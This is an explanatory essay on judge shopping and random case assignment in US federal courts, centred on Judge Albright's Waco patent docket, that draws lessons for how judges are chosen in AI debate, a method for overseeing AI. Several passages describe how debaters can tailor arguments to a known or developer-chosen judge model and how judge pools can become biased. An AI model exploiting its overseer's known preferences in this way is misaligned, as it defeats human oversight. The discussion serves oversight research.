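# Judge shopping and random case assignment in courts, and what they suggest for choosing the judges of AI debates

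## How is a judge assigned to a case, and why does AI debate face the same question?

Judge shopping means steering a lawsuit toward or away from a particular judge. Courts in the United States guard against it mainly by assigning judges at random, but this fails wherever a party can arrange for only one judge to be in the draw. In AI debate, a method of supervising AI, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human or AI judge decides between them. Whoever runs these debates must also decide who will judge, and courts have long experience of what goes wrong when the rules for choosing a judge are loose.

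### Districts, divisions and the deck

Vladeck explains in *The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions* that there are 94 federal trial courts, called district courts, with one in Arizona and four in New York. Most districts are split into smaller parts, called divisions in many states, so that parties and jurors need not travel across half a state. Congress draws the boundaries. The U.S. Code's chapter *District Courts* (2022), for example, splits the Northern District of Alabama into seven divisions, one of which, the Northwestern Division, consists of three named counties with a court at Florence. Texas has four districts and 27 divisions.

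Congress drew the boundaries of the federal court districts but left the assignment of cases to the judges. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 137, a court with more than one judge divides its business by its own rules and orders. The chief judge enforces those rules and assigns any cases they do not cover. If the judges cannot agree on rules or orders, the judicial council of their circuit, the regional body above them, makes the orders. The statute does not mention random assignment, and Nair (2025) concludes in *Get in, Litigants* that a chief judge may therefore use any mechanism at all.

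Congress has occasionally required random assignment. Since 2018, a second part of § 137 has required it for disputes over the licence fees of certain music-rights societies, and has excluded any judge who already supervises such a society. A ten-year patent programme enacted in 2011 used up to two draws. The first included every judge of the court. If the judge drawn had not volunteered for patent work, that judge could decline the case, and a second draw then assigned it to one of the volunteers. These are exceptions to the general rule, which lets the court decide how to assign an ordinary lawsuit.

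Most courts assign cases by some form of lottery. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, says that before computers its clerk kept a shuffled deck of 3-by-5 cards, with each judge's name on several cards, and gave every new case to the judge on the top card. The same judge could come up several times in a row. Software now does the shuffling, and lawyers often call the system a "wheel". The aim was to stop both lawyers from picking judges and judges from picking cases. A federal court in Washington gave similar reasons in a 2000 decision that Macfarlane (2024) quotes, and added that random assignment spreads the work fairly and avoids the appearance of favouritism.

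A random draw need not give every judge an equal chance of getting a case, and Dallas is an example. Under the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026), in force since 13 April 2026, ten judges share the cases that parties file in the Dallas Division as follows.

| Judge | Civil cases | Criminal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Judge O'Connor | 5% | 10% |
| Judges Lindsay, Kinkeade, Scholer, Starr and Brown | 12% each | 14% each |
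| Senior Judge Fish | 6% | 0% |
| Senior Judge Fitzwater | 9% | 0% |
| Senior Judge Godbey | 11% | 10% |
| Senior Judge Boyle | 9% | 10% |

The wording still refers to a deck of cards. When a judge draws a criminal case with several defendants, the clerk removes one "additional card" of that judge's from the deck for every five defendants, so a judge with a twenty-defendant case loses four extra cards and becomes less likely to draw the next case. The clerk also doesn't assign certain kinds of case, including patent cases and proposed class actions, to senior judges (older judges who usually carry a lighter load), so a class action filed in Dallas goes to one of six judges. If the clerk keeps the remaining shares in proportion, each of the five judges with a 12% share has about an 18% chance of getting it, and the chief judge has about an 8% chance.

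The court sets these shares by workload and revises them openly. The Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 3-358* (2025), in force from the previous October, gave the five judges in the second row 15% of criminal cases each and Judge Boyle 5%.

A judge's share of cases can also be 100%. Chief Judge O'Connor draws one Dallas civil case in twenty, but under a 2022 order that Nair cites, he received every case in the Wichita Falls division of the same district. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk likewise received every case in Amarillo. In January 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Sole Judge to Hear All Cases in Three North Texas Divisions* reported that Judge Wes Hendrix would hear all cases in Lubbock, Abilene and San Angelo. The Northern District of Texas tells the public that a random draw decides who gets each civil case, but in these divisions the draw includes only one judge.

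Such a place is called a single-judge division because all, or nearly all, of its new civil cases go to one judge. Vladeck counted eight among the 27 Texas divisions in March 2023, including only those where one judge received 100% of new civil cases. Judges use the term too, as in the Western District of Texas' *Amended Order Assigning Business of the Court* (2022). Under that order, if the judge of a single-judge division has to step aside from a case, the clerk draws a replacement from another division, and the replacement may give the original judge a case of about equal weight in exchange.

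A little algebra shows why this arrangement turns a choice of courthouse into a choice of judge. Let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the plaintiff's chance of winning before judge *j*, and let *w<sub>dj</sub>* be the share of division *d*'s cases that go to judge *j*. A plaintiff who files in division *d* then wins with probability

*P<sub>d</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w<sub>dj</sub>* *p<sub>j</sub>*.

The plaintiff picks the *d* with the largest *P<sub>d</sub>*. In a single-judge division, *P<sub>d</sub>* is just that judge's *p<sub>j</sub>*. As an invented example, suppose a district has ten judges, and the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning before each of nine of them and a 90% chance before the tenth. If the case is assigned at random, with each judge equally likely, the plaintiff has a 54% chance of winning. Filing in the tenth judge's single-judge division raises that to 90%. The difference of 36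 percentage points is the selection gain, which is what a party gains by getting a favourable judge instead of an average one.

If every division draws from all the judges of the district with the same weights, *P<sub>d</sub>* is the same everywhere, so a litigant gains nothing by choosing a courthouse. Some courts already use this system, called district-wide assignment. A document on the U.S. Courts website gives the example of the Northern District of New York, a large district with many divisions where every judge takes cases from every division. The drawback, as Vladeck notes, is that judges have to travel.

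### Why the law tolerates forum shopping and condemns judge shopping

Forum shopping is choosing among the courts that could hear a case, without control over which judge of the chosen court gets it. American law accepts forum shopping because several courts often have authority over the same dispute and somebody has to choose between them. The Supreme Court has called this choice the "plaintiff's venue privilege". Judge shopping is not accepted in the same way. Gouzoules (2024), in *Choosing Your Judge*, calls it a contradiction that lawyers treat forum shopping as normal while courts regard attempts to manipulate the assignment of a case as abusive and sometimes punish them.

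Nair defends the distinction between picking a pool of judges and picking a judge on the ground that only the second makes it certain who will hear the case. When Hawaii challenged President Trump's travel ban in its own federal court, it had a fifty percent chance of drawing a Republican-appointed judge. Groups that sued the Bush administration in California filed in districts with at least ten judges, including appointees of both parties. These plaintiffs improved their odds but could still draw a judge they did not want, whereas a plaintiff who files in a single-judge division knows who the judge will be. Mead, in *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law*, also treats the two as different kinds of act.

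On the algebra above, judge shopping seems to differ from forum shopping only in degree. Forum shopping also raises *P<sub>d</sub>*, and a district whose judges all think alike offers nearly as much advantage as a single-judge division does. Vladeck concedes that in some districts presidents of one party appointed every judge, but answers that those judges still do not all rule the same way in every case. That is a fair reason to think the advantage is smaller in such districts, but it does not establish a sharp line between the two practices.

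His argument from appearances is stronger. When a plaintiff files where only one judge sits, everybody can see which judge the plaintiff wanted, and people will suspect the ruling even if the judge is fair. Choosing among pools of judges, however slanted the choice, doesn't show that the plaintiff wanted a particular judge.

Single-judge divisions have defenders too. Ho (2025), a federal appeals judge, values having a judge from the litigants' own community in *Forum Shopping, Forum Shaming, and the Fear of Being Booed*, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote in 2021 that Congress had shaped districts and divisions partly to provide judges with such ties. This is a good argument for a car accident in Amarillo, but a much weaker one for a challenge to a national rule, which affects Amarillo no more than anywhere else. Mead argues roughly the same, that courts may let people file near home for convenience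 but can reasonably insist on the usual random assignment when convenience is not at stake. The Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, took a similar view in March 2024, when it asked for district-wide assignment in suits that seek to block or compel government action.

Judge shopping also happens outside politics. Many patent owners filed their cases with a single judge in Waco, and *Judge Shopping in Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* describes how large companies in bankruptcy also went from choosing the district to choosing the judge. Three of the country's 375 bankruptcy judges heard 55% of the large public-company cases filed in 2020. Gouzoules finds judge shopping less worrying in such cases than in challenges to regulation, where one ruling can bind the whole nation. On this view, how much the judge's identity matters depends on the kind of question the judge has to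 answer.

### What the judge does in an AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss. Developers train the model through self-play, in which it debates itself repeatedly. After training, users can skip the debate and take the opening answer, because a model trained to face rebuttals should open with an answer it can defend.

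A debate verdict therefore affects more than most court judgments do. It decides one debate and also rewards whatever style of argument won, which the model then uses in answers that no judge sees.

Debate is meant to help a supervisor who may know far less than the system being supervised. A person cannot check a plan that is too complicated to follow, but may not have to if a rival of equal ability is looking for the flaw and has a strong incentive to point it out. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to follow only the one line of dispute that both sides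 thought decisive, not all the arguments about all the destinations.

They support this with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, a simple procedure *H* that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps takes the judge's place. If *H* answers questions alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If a single system supplies an answer *x* and *H* only checks it, they can solve problems in the larger class NP, where the test is whether some *x* makes *H(q, x)* true. Adding an opponent makes the test stricter, because *H* must accept some *x* whatever reply *y* the opponent gives. With polynomially many alternating turns and perfect play on both sides, debate can solve the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

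Counting primes shows how debate works. Alice claims a count of the primes up to 2<sup>100</sup>, a range far too large to check, and a count for the lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong, and Bob says which. They then split that half in the same way. After about a hundred rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

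In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original debate scheme could require exponential work from the honest side, and they offer protocols that avoid this. Experiments with people and language models have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists an early study in which debate did not help judges and later ones in which it did.

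### Where the judge's identity matters

It makes no difference who judges the prime-counting debate, because any competent person who tests the last number gets the same result, and that result settles the debate. The notation above treats the judge, *H*, as one fixed procedure, and this simplification is harmless as long as all judges agree on the final step.

In the holiday question, every judge will accept that a passport takes two weeks, but judges can disagree about whether a holiday should be warm. A judge who likes snow would have sent the same debate in a different direction. Irving and colleagues give another sample question, "Should we interview Eve?", with her résumé attached. The debaters can establish what is on the résumé, but when the dispute narrows to whether three years in one job show loyalty or a lack of ambition, the judge's own view settles it, because no further fact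 can. Two judges with different views amount to two different procedures, *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub>, and perfect play before each can end in different answers. Most questions of value and strategy likewise have no answer key that could later show the judge was wrong.

*AI safety via debate* (2018) acknowledges that one could reasonably believe in debate for telling cats from dogs in photographs but doubt it for complex moral questions. It asks whether people can be talked out of mistaken moral sentiments, and it raises the problem of belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already likes its conclusion. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also questions whether truth keeps its advantage when statements are hard to fact-check. The remedies suggested in *AI safety via debate* include a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges and extra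 weight for people who have shown that they judge well. Both are rules for assigning judges, though the paper gives them only a few lines.

Irving and colleagues recommend legal argument as a model to study, since in court too experts address a judge or jury with no training in the subject. The parallel is imperfect because a defence lawyer has to argue for the client, whereas an AI debater may choose its answer and may even agree with its opponent. AI debate also has no plaintiff looking for a convenient courthouse. But somebody still has to choose the judge, and any rule for doing so must specify who picks the judge, how the draw works, and when the parties learn the result.

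Under Section 137, the judges of each court decide who hears a case, but where a division has only one judge, a plaintiff can choose that judge by filing there. In AI debate, the developer recruits or builds the judge by default. The developer also trains the debaters, and may well care how a question about its own products is decided.

The Dallas draw includes ten judges with published weights, while Amarillo has had only one judge. A debate also needs a pool of people or models from which to choose its judge, and that pool can shrink without anybody deciding that it should. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. If a developer uses one such model throughout, every debate will have the same judge, as every case does in a single-judge division.

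When the parties learn who the judge is matters even if the draw is fair. An Amarillo plaintiff could know the judge before writing the complaint. In Dallas the parties find out after the plaintiff has filed, too late to choose the judge but early enough to write every later brief with that judge in mind. The advantage a party gets from writing for a known judge is the tailoring gain, and a random draw does not remove it. The organisers of an AI debate could name the judge before the opening answers, after them, or not until the verdict.

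In the 2018 paper's only experiment, the debaters had full access to their judge. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels in total to a judge program. Before each move, they simulated 10,000 continuations against that judge. Honesty still did well, and the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate. Successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, which the paper attributes mostly to a rule against revealing blank pixels. However, every image had a correct label, so the experiment did not test a question on which competent judges disagree.

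## What happened when patent owners could choose one judge in Waco?

From September 2018 until July 2022, a patent owner who sued in Waco knew that Alan Albright would be the judge. He was the only district judge in that division of the Western District of Texas, and he wanted patent cases. In 2021 he received nearly a quarter of all patent cases filed in the United States. The court then ended the arrangement for patent suits filed in Waco, and plaintiffs looked for other judges they could be sure of getting.

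### How Waco came within reach

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, and only federal courts hear suits over infringement. Until 2017 the owner could sue a large company in practically any federal district. Gugliuzza and Anderson's *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?* describes how the Eastern District of Texas attracted these suits. T. John Ward became the judge in Marshall, a town of 23,000 people, in 1999. He borrowed much of his patent procedure from a California court but cut the time for exchanging evidence from eighteen months to nine. Patent filings in the district rose from 32 in 2002 to more than 200 in 2006. In 2015 the district received nearly half of the country's patent cases, and 1,686 of them went to Ward's successor, Rodney Gilstrap. For years every patent case filed in Marshall went to one judge, so a plaintiff could choose that judge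 by selecting "Marshall" on the court's electronic filing system.

The Supreme Court made this much harder in *TC Heartland* (2017). A patent owner can now sue an American company only in its state of incorporation, or in a district where it has infringed the patent and has a regular place of business. Few large technology companies had premises in the mostly rural Eastern District, and Apple closed its two stores there to avoid being sued in the district. The Western District, however, includes Austin, where practically every big technology company has an office. An office in Austin was enough for a suit in Waco, because the venue test applies to the whole district. Many federal courts also require a factual link between the case and the division where the plaintiff files it, but the Texas courts that patent owners favoured did not.

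Albright took the bench the year after *TC Heartland*. He had been a patent litigator, and from the start he invited patent owners to his court in talks at conferences, at dinners hosted by patent valuation companies and on law firms' webcasts. The law firm Goodwin's *Chief Judge of Western District of Texas Changes Waco Patent Case Assignment* reports that Albright's predecessor handled 44 patent cases in 16 years, while Albright received 2,522 in less than four. The Western District's share of the country's patent suits rose from 3% in 2018 to 24% in 2021, and Albright alone had 23%. *Forum Crowding* (Narechania, Kisch and Scoville, 2024) cites a separate count that also gives Albright 23%, with 875 of 3,843 suits by mid-December 2021, or about three new cases every working day.

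### The procedures that drew plaintiffs

In the Amarillo and Dallas calculations, the gain from choosing a judge was a better chance of winning. In patent suits much of the gain comes in settlement, because most cases never reach a verdict. Gugliuzza and Anderson cite research showing that over 80% of the infringement suits filed in 2010 and 2012 settled, and they argue that plaintiffs therefore look for procedures that give them leverage in negotiation.

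Suppose a defendant has a chance *p* of losing damages *L*, and a full defence costs *c*. Fighting to the end costs the defendant *pL* + *c* on average, so it should accept any settlement below that. A judge can raise this figure without changing *p*. In an invented case, damages are $2 million, the defendant has a 25% chance of losing, and a full defence costs $3 million. The defendant should pay up to $3.5 million to settle. If a different judge would first hear a motion that costs $200,000 and has an even chance of ending the case, the expected cost of fighting falls to $0.2 million plus half of $3.5 million, or $1.95 million. The patent owner would win equally often at trial before either judge, but could demand up to $1.55 million more to settle before the first.

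This suits non-practising entities, which own patents but make no products, and which filed most of the suits in the Eastern District. Gugliuzza and Anderson describe their usual strategy as filing a case, spending as little as possible, avoiding early dismissal, and settling, often for less than the defence would have cost. A plaintiff that never intends to go to trial has little use for a judge who favours patent owners there.

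Albright's procedures raised the cost of fighting a patent suit. Soon after taking the bench, he issued a standing order for patent cases that set early deadlines for each side to state its position on infringement and on whether the patent was valid. The order also set an early date for the hearing at which the judge decides what the patent's words mean. Cases reached trial in about 24 months.

That speed also affected a second line of defence. An accused company can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the Patent Office, to cancel the patent, and can ask the court to pause the lawsuit (a "stay") while the Board decides. According to Goodwin, the Board routinely refused to hear these challenges if a case was pending in Waco, because the trial there would come so soon. Defendants in Waco filed only 12 motions for such a stay between 2019 and mid-2022, and lost 67% of them.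 Twelve motions are too few to judge him by, but the fact that defendants in some 2,500 cases filed so few suggests more strongly that they saw no point in asking.

Albright was also reluctant to dismiss cases early. In one standard early motion, the defendant argues that the patent covers something nobody may patent, such as an abstract idea. Gugliuzza and Anderson report that defendants in his court had "all but given up" on using this motion to end cases quickly.

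Albright was also reluctant to let cases leave. A defendant can ask for a transfer to a more convenient district, and he usually said no. Even when he agreed to move a case to the Austin division of his own district, he often kept it. IPWatchdog recounts that VLSI's three suits against Intel all moved to Austin but stayed on his docket, and two returned to Waco for trial because the pandemic had closed the Austin courthouse. Without this reluctance, his other procedures would have helped patent owners much less, because a defendant who expected a slower and more sceptical judge elsewhere would have asked to go there.

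### The Federal Circuit's response

Patent appeals from the whole country go to one court, the Federal Circuit. It normally hears an appeal only after a case has ended, but in exceptional circumstances it can issue a writ of mandamus, which orders a judge to correct a clear error immediately. From October 2020 to the end of 2022, the Federal Circuit used this writ more than twenty times to overturn Albright's refusals to transfer a case. Gugliuzza and Anderson note that all the other federal appeals courts together granted one mandamus petition about venue over roughly the same period.

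Despite such a clear signal from a higher court, Albright received nearly a quarter of the nation's patent suits in 2021, in the middle of that run of writs. Each writ moved a single case, after a defendant had paid lawyers to petition for it, and none affected who would get the next case filed in Waco. Klerman and Reilly (2016) had already pointed out in *Forum Selling* that judges who want to attract cases have the most freedom in matters that appeals courts seldom review, such as scheduling, the exchange of evidence and other questions left to the trial judge's discretion. The Federal Circuit had much less control over how quickly a case went to trial, or how willing a judge was to hear an early motion, than it had over transfers.

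### An even split at trial

Patent owners won about half of their trials before Albright, fewer than one might expect if he had been biased toward them. Law360's *How Did Litigants Fare In Judge Albright's 55 Patent Trials?* reported a near-even split between patent owners and accused infringers over his eight years, and added that this surprised many attorneys. Gugliuzza and Anderson had earlier found that patent owners won 11 of the 21 jury trials he held up to the end of May 2023.

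The split is fair evidence against the crudest accusation, that a patent owner who got to trial in Waco was sure to win. It also gives some support to Albright's defenders. One of them, his former law clerk Peter Tong, said in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright's Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026) that being "fair, fast, and efficient" had made the judge a target for lawyers who represent defendants.

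The tally of verdicts is weak evidence about why plaintiffs came. Albright received at least 2,522 patent cases, so the 55 trials account for at most about 2% of them. Settlement leverage would show in the rest, which the tally leaves out. The cases that reach trial are also an unrepresentative sample. Both sides have usually looked at the evidence and disagreed about who would win, since otherwise they would have settled, and plaintiffs and defendants tend to win such cases at fairly even rates whatever the judge is like.

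Timing is also a problem, because the many plaintiffs who filed in Waco from 2019 to 2021 could not have known how trials would go over the following years. They filed knowing about the standing order and the judge's invitations.

Counting wins also leaves out their size. In 2021 a Waco jury awarded VLSI $2.18 billion against Intel, though the Federal Circuit later overturned the verdict in part. A chance at an award that large can be worth more to a plaintiff than a dozen ordinary wins.

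Half may not even be a neutral result. Gugliuzza and Anderson cite figures for cases filed in 2008 and 2009 in which patent owners won 26% of the time nationally and 45% of the time in the Eastern District of Texas. Those figures come from a different period and may not measure the same thing as Albright's jury trials, so they cannot show that his courtroom favored patent owners, but they make 50% a poor benchmark for fairness. Similarly, equal numbers of wins for two AI debaters would prove little about the judge if one side had chosen which questions to bring to that judge.

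### Why a judge would compete for cases

Federal judges have fixed salaries and life tenure, so extra cases bring them more work but no more pay. Klerman and Reilly use the term "forum selling" for a court's efforts to attract lawsuits, and they think the Eastern District's judges probably wanted prestige and business for the local economy. They don't treat the term as an accusation. They leave open whether a judge who uses broad discretion to help plaintiffs because he wants more cases is behaving worse than one who does so from conviction.

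Gugliuzza and Anderson give a longer list of motives, the mildest of which is that judges find patent work interesting. Albright said he enjoyed learning one new technology after another. Ward told a panel that "Nothing would be worse than trying nothing but FELA cases", meaning suits by injured railway workers. Patent cases also bring skilled and expensive lawyers, who make a judge's job easier and more enjoyable. The Waco court had time for these cases because it had only 3% of the district's criminal cases.

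Fame is another motive. Conference organisers invite well-known patent judges to resorts, and the Eastern District's conference for judges and lawyers has included dinner at the Dallas Cowboys' stadium, skeet shooting and indoor skydiving. At least four district judges known for patent work won promotion to a federal appeals court in two decades. Gugliuzza and Anderson also list as motives the judge's views about what the law should be, money for local lawyers and businesses, extra staff, and a career after leaving the bench.

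Albright's career fits the last of these. After stepping down he became a partner in the intellectual property litigation team of a large firm in Austin, according to Law360's *Judge Albright Joins A&O Shearman In Austin*. But this is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2018, because he was already an experienced patent litigator and could presumably have had such a job without becoming a judge.

Albright had motives for attracting patent cases, but he could also guarantee plaintiffs, before they filed, that he would hear their case. Most judges who like patent cases can't do that, and Gugliuzza and Anderson consider it the one feature that any court seeking cases must provide. When Congress set up the two-draw patent programme in 2011, 94 judges from 14 courts volunteered for extra patent cases, though Gugliuzza and Anderson know of no other former patent lawyer on the bench who went as far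 as Albright to attract them. Some judges have discouraged patent suits instead. In Delaware, where the suits arrive whether the judges want them or not because many companies are incorporated there, Chief Judge Colm Connolly ordered plaintiffs to disclose who was financing their cases, and filings fell by more than 30% in the next five months.

Klerman and Reilly explain why such competition favours plaintiffs. Plaintiffs choose the court, so a judge who wants more cases has to please them and gains nothing by pleasing defendants. This incentive has a large effect even if only a few judges respond to it, because those few will attract a disproportionate share of the cases.

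The incentive changes when both sides choose the court together. Two companies writing a contract don't know which of them will later sue, so they have reason to name a competent, neutral court. New York has attracted large commercial contracts by offering expert judges and efficient case management, which help both parties.

A defender of forum selling could reply that most courts favor defendants too much, so a few courts that favor patent owners would restore the balance. Klerman and Reilly answer that most commentators think patent law is already too strong, though many patent owners would disagree. Even if the defender is right, nothing in the competition for cases would stop a court from going further in favor of patent owners once it had restored the balance.

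An AI model has no use for the personal benefits a human judge might get from attracting cases, but the company that supplies it may want customers. If the developer of the debaters can choose freely among competing judge models, suppliers have a reason to build judges the developer will like, and no reason to build judges that would please the people who have to live with the verdicts. Judges could become biased without any supplier intending it, if developers kept returning to the ones whose verdicts they found reasonable.

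### What crowding did to other cases

Most criticism of Waco was about fairness to the companies that patent owners sued. Narechania and colleagues asked about the effect on other people in the same courts, such as criminal defendants and civil rights plaintiffs, who have far less choice over which court hears their cases. They call this effect "forum crowding".

The researchers first compared how quickly judges finished cases and found that some judges moved faster when their courts became crowded. To tell whether these judges had become careless or more efficient, the researchers looked at how often the losing side appealed and how often it won those appeals. Patent law suits this test because patent appeals from Texas go to the Federal Circuit, while nearly all other appeals go to the Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court. A surge of patent suits in Waco therefore gives the trial judge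 more work without giving any to the appeals judges who review his other decisions. Bert Huang had earlier found that busy appeals judges are more likely to uphold the decision under review, so if the surge had reached both courts, overworked appeals judges might have let any extra mistakes by the trial judge stand.

Gugliuzza and Anderson report that reversals were more common in crowded districts, and that judges who had shown a preference for patent cases made worse decisions. Narechania and colleagues say only that in some crowded courts other cases "may get short shrift".

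The link with a preference for patents could mean that these judges ran out of time or that they cared less about the rest of their work. Spreading the patent cases over more judges would fix only the lack of time. The measure also leaves out mistakes in rushed decisions that nobody appeals, and people with little money are probably the least likely to appeal.

### The order of July 2022

By late 2021, Senators Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy had asked Chief Justice Roberts to have the Judicial Conference examine how courts assign patent cases, and Roberts promised in his year-end report that it would. Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Spreads Patent Case Duties, Curbing Judge Albright* (2022) reported that on 25 July 2022 the district's own chief judge, Orlando Garcia, ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco be randomly assigned to one of 12 judges to "equitably distribute" them.

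Albright was one of the 12 judges, so if each was equally likely to be assigned a case, a plaintiff's chance of getting him in Waco fell from 100% to about 8%. Goodwin pointed out that plaintiffs might also lose the local jury, since it was unclear whether a judge in San Antonio or El Paso would hold the trial in Waco or in their own city. Albright kept the cases already on his docket. According to Winston & Strawn's *New Policy Impacts Patent Case Assignments Filed in Waco* (2022), he had 866 of the district's 906 open patent cases.

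The reform was easy to undo. In November 2022, shortly before his term as chief judge ended, Garcia signed an amended order that appeared to give Albright every Waco case again. Garcia's successor, Alia Moses, restored the random draw on 16 December, according to the law firm Naman Howell's *WDTX* (2022). Section 137 lets a court change such a rule whenever it likes, and each of these changes took one signature.

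Albright's caseload shrank slowly at first because the court still sent him new suits that were related to his old ones. RPX's *Judge Albright Still Sees Most of Waco's Patent Cases* put his share of Waco's new patent filings at 48% in the second quarter of 2024, almost two years after the random draw began. RPX has an interest in the subject because it sells services to companies that face patent suits, but Gugliuzza and Anderson also describe many new cases reaching him this way. Moses tightened the rule in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Assigning the Business of the Court* (2024), signed on 30 May. It kept the draw and listed the 12 judges by name, but anyone who wanted related cases brought together now had to persuade the judge who already had the case. By the last quarter of that year, Albright's share of the national caseload had fallen to 1%, according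 to RPX's *West Texas Reforms Trimmed Judge Albright's Caseload in 2024* (2025).

| Period | Albright's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23% of new patent suits in the country | Goodwin |
| July 2022 | 96% of open patent cases in the Western District | Winston & Strawn |
| 2022 | 77% of patent litigation in the Western District | Bloomberg Law |
| February 2023 | Over 20% of the country's patent caseload | Narechania and colleagues |
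| April to June 2024 | 48% of new patent suits in Waco | RPX |
| October to December 2024 | 1% of the country's patent caseload | RPX |

These figures measure different things, and a share of open cases always lags behind a share of new ones, but the trend is clear. Narechania and colleagues had only the early results when they called the 2022 order unsuccessful. That conclusion was reasonable given the figures for February 2023, but it now looks premature.

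If patent owners had kept filing in Waco at the 2021 rate, a one-in-twelve draw would have given Albright about 2% of the country's patent cases, plus the related ones. He had only 1% (the last figure in the table), including related cases. Many patent owners must have stopped filing in Waco once they could no longer count on getting him, which suggests that the location itself had never mattered much to them.

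Albright received just over 130 patent cases in the year to April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's own count, which serves as a check on RPX's. LexisNexis' *Lex Machina 2026 Patent Litigation Report* (2026) counted 4,547 new patent suits nationwide in 2025, so his share was roughly 3%. The small recovery is probably due to his move to Austin. From February 2025 he received 40% of the cases filed there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Magnet Albright to Start Hearing Cases in Austin* (2025), and the random draw for Waco's patent cases did not apply to Austin.

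### Where the cases went

Garcia's order left patent cases filed in the district's other divisions out of the random draw, as the law firm Akin Gump pointed out within three days in *New Patent Cases Filed in Waco Will Be Randomly Assigned* (2022). One of those divisions was Midland-Odessa, where David Counts was the only district judge.

Like Albright, Counts had been a patent litigator. RPX reports that he adopted a standing order for patent cases, based largely on Albright's, one week after the Waco order took effect. He had seen almost no patent cases as a judge before then. In 2024 patent owners sued 76 defendants in his court, twice as many as the year before. Non-practising entities brought 95% of this litigation, and a single law firm represented about three quarters of them. That firm's filings therefore accounted for much of the early growth in Midland-Odessa.

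Other reporting supports the main outline, though only RPX gives the date of the standing order. Gugliuzza and Anderson mention signs from December 2022 that other judges in the district would adopt Albright's procedures. Bloomberg Law found that Counts received more patent cases than Albright in the year to April 2026, and Kass (2026) wrote in *Will WDTX Remain A Patent Fixture Without Albright?* that Albright was no longer the top patent judge even in his own district. It is less certain that Counts gives plaintiffs everything Albright did. RPX noted that, at the start of 2025, Counts had not yet granted a contested stay or transfer, and that it was too early to know his approach to either.

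Many more cases went to the Eastern District. RPX's *High Damage Awards In 2025* (2026) reports that the district regained first place among patent courts in the second quarter of 2023, less than a year after Garcia's order, and that Gilstrap accounted for just under 20% of the country's patent litigation in 2025. Law360's *2025 Patent Litigation* confirms that the Eastern District had considerably more patent suits than the Western, and the LexisNexis report also says that patent suits remained concentrated there. The figure for Gilstrap is RPX's own. If that share applies to the number of suits filed, he received about 900 in 2025, roughly as many as Albright did in 2021.

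Marshall offered patent owners a predictable judge, as Waco had. Under an order of December 2021, Gilstrap receives 90% of the civil cases filed there. If the defendant had a place of business in the Eastern District, a patent owner could file in Marshall and have a 90% chance of getting Gilstrap, compared with an 8% chance of getting Albright in Waco. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) attributes the overloading of another Texas court to the attempt to spread Waco's cases.

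That is probably too strong. Patent filings rose by 19.6% across the country in 2025, while patent owners were doing better before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, and the Eastern District would have received some of those suits anyway. It had also been patent owners' favourite court long before Waco. But the timing of its return to first place, and how quickly plaintiffs left Waco, make it likely that a large part of the shift came from suits that would otherwise have been filed in Waco.

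The Western District had changed how judges were assigned at one courthouse and left the others alone. No wider rule covered those other courthouses, since the 2024 guidance asked for district-wide assignment in challenges to government action, which don't include ordinary patent suits. Someone organising AI debates could make the same mistake by drawing judges at random for some subjects, such as medicine, while sending everything labelled "general science" to one judge model and letting the developer label the questions.

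### After Albright

Albright's plan to leave the bench became public in April 2026. *The Future Of WDTX Patent Litigation After Judge Albright* (Lantier, Cohen and Herriot, 2026) reports that Christopher Wolfe, until then a state judge, received his commission for the Waco seat on 23 April. Albright left on 31 August. Within days Moses had cancelled the trial dates and hearings in his remaining cases while the court found new judges for them. *Trial Dates Vacated In Former Albright Cases, Schedules Stay* (Davis, 2026) reported that all other deadlines remained in force. A quick trial had been one of the main reasons plaintiffs chose Albright, and those still waiting for one lost their dates when he left.

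Moses had reorganised the district's work a month earlier. Under the court's *Amended Order Assigning the Business of the Court* (2026), in force since 1 August, Waco is no longer a single-judge division for civil cases. Wolfe receives 70% of them and Leon Schydlower, who also hears cases in El Paso, receives 30%. Patent cases are excluded from this split and are still assigned at random under the May 2024 order. That order's list of judges includes Albright, who has left, and omits Wolfe, the new judge in Waco. As the two orders are worded, Wolfe therefore cannot be assigned a patent case filed in Waco.

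Counts keeps every case filed in the Midland-Odessa and Pecos divisions. In May, *Texas court order reshapes patent venue strategy after Albright pullback* (Scherer, 2026) identified Midland-Odessa as an option for patent owners who wanted certainty about their judge, and the August order leaves that option open.

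## How were lawsuits over federal policy steered to chosen judges in Texas?

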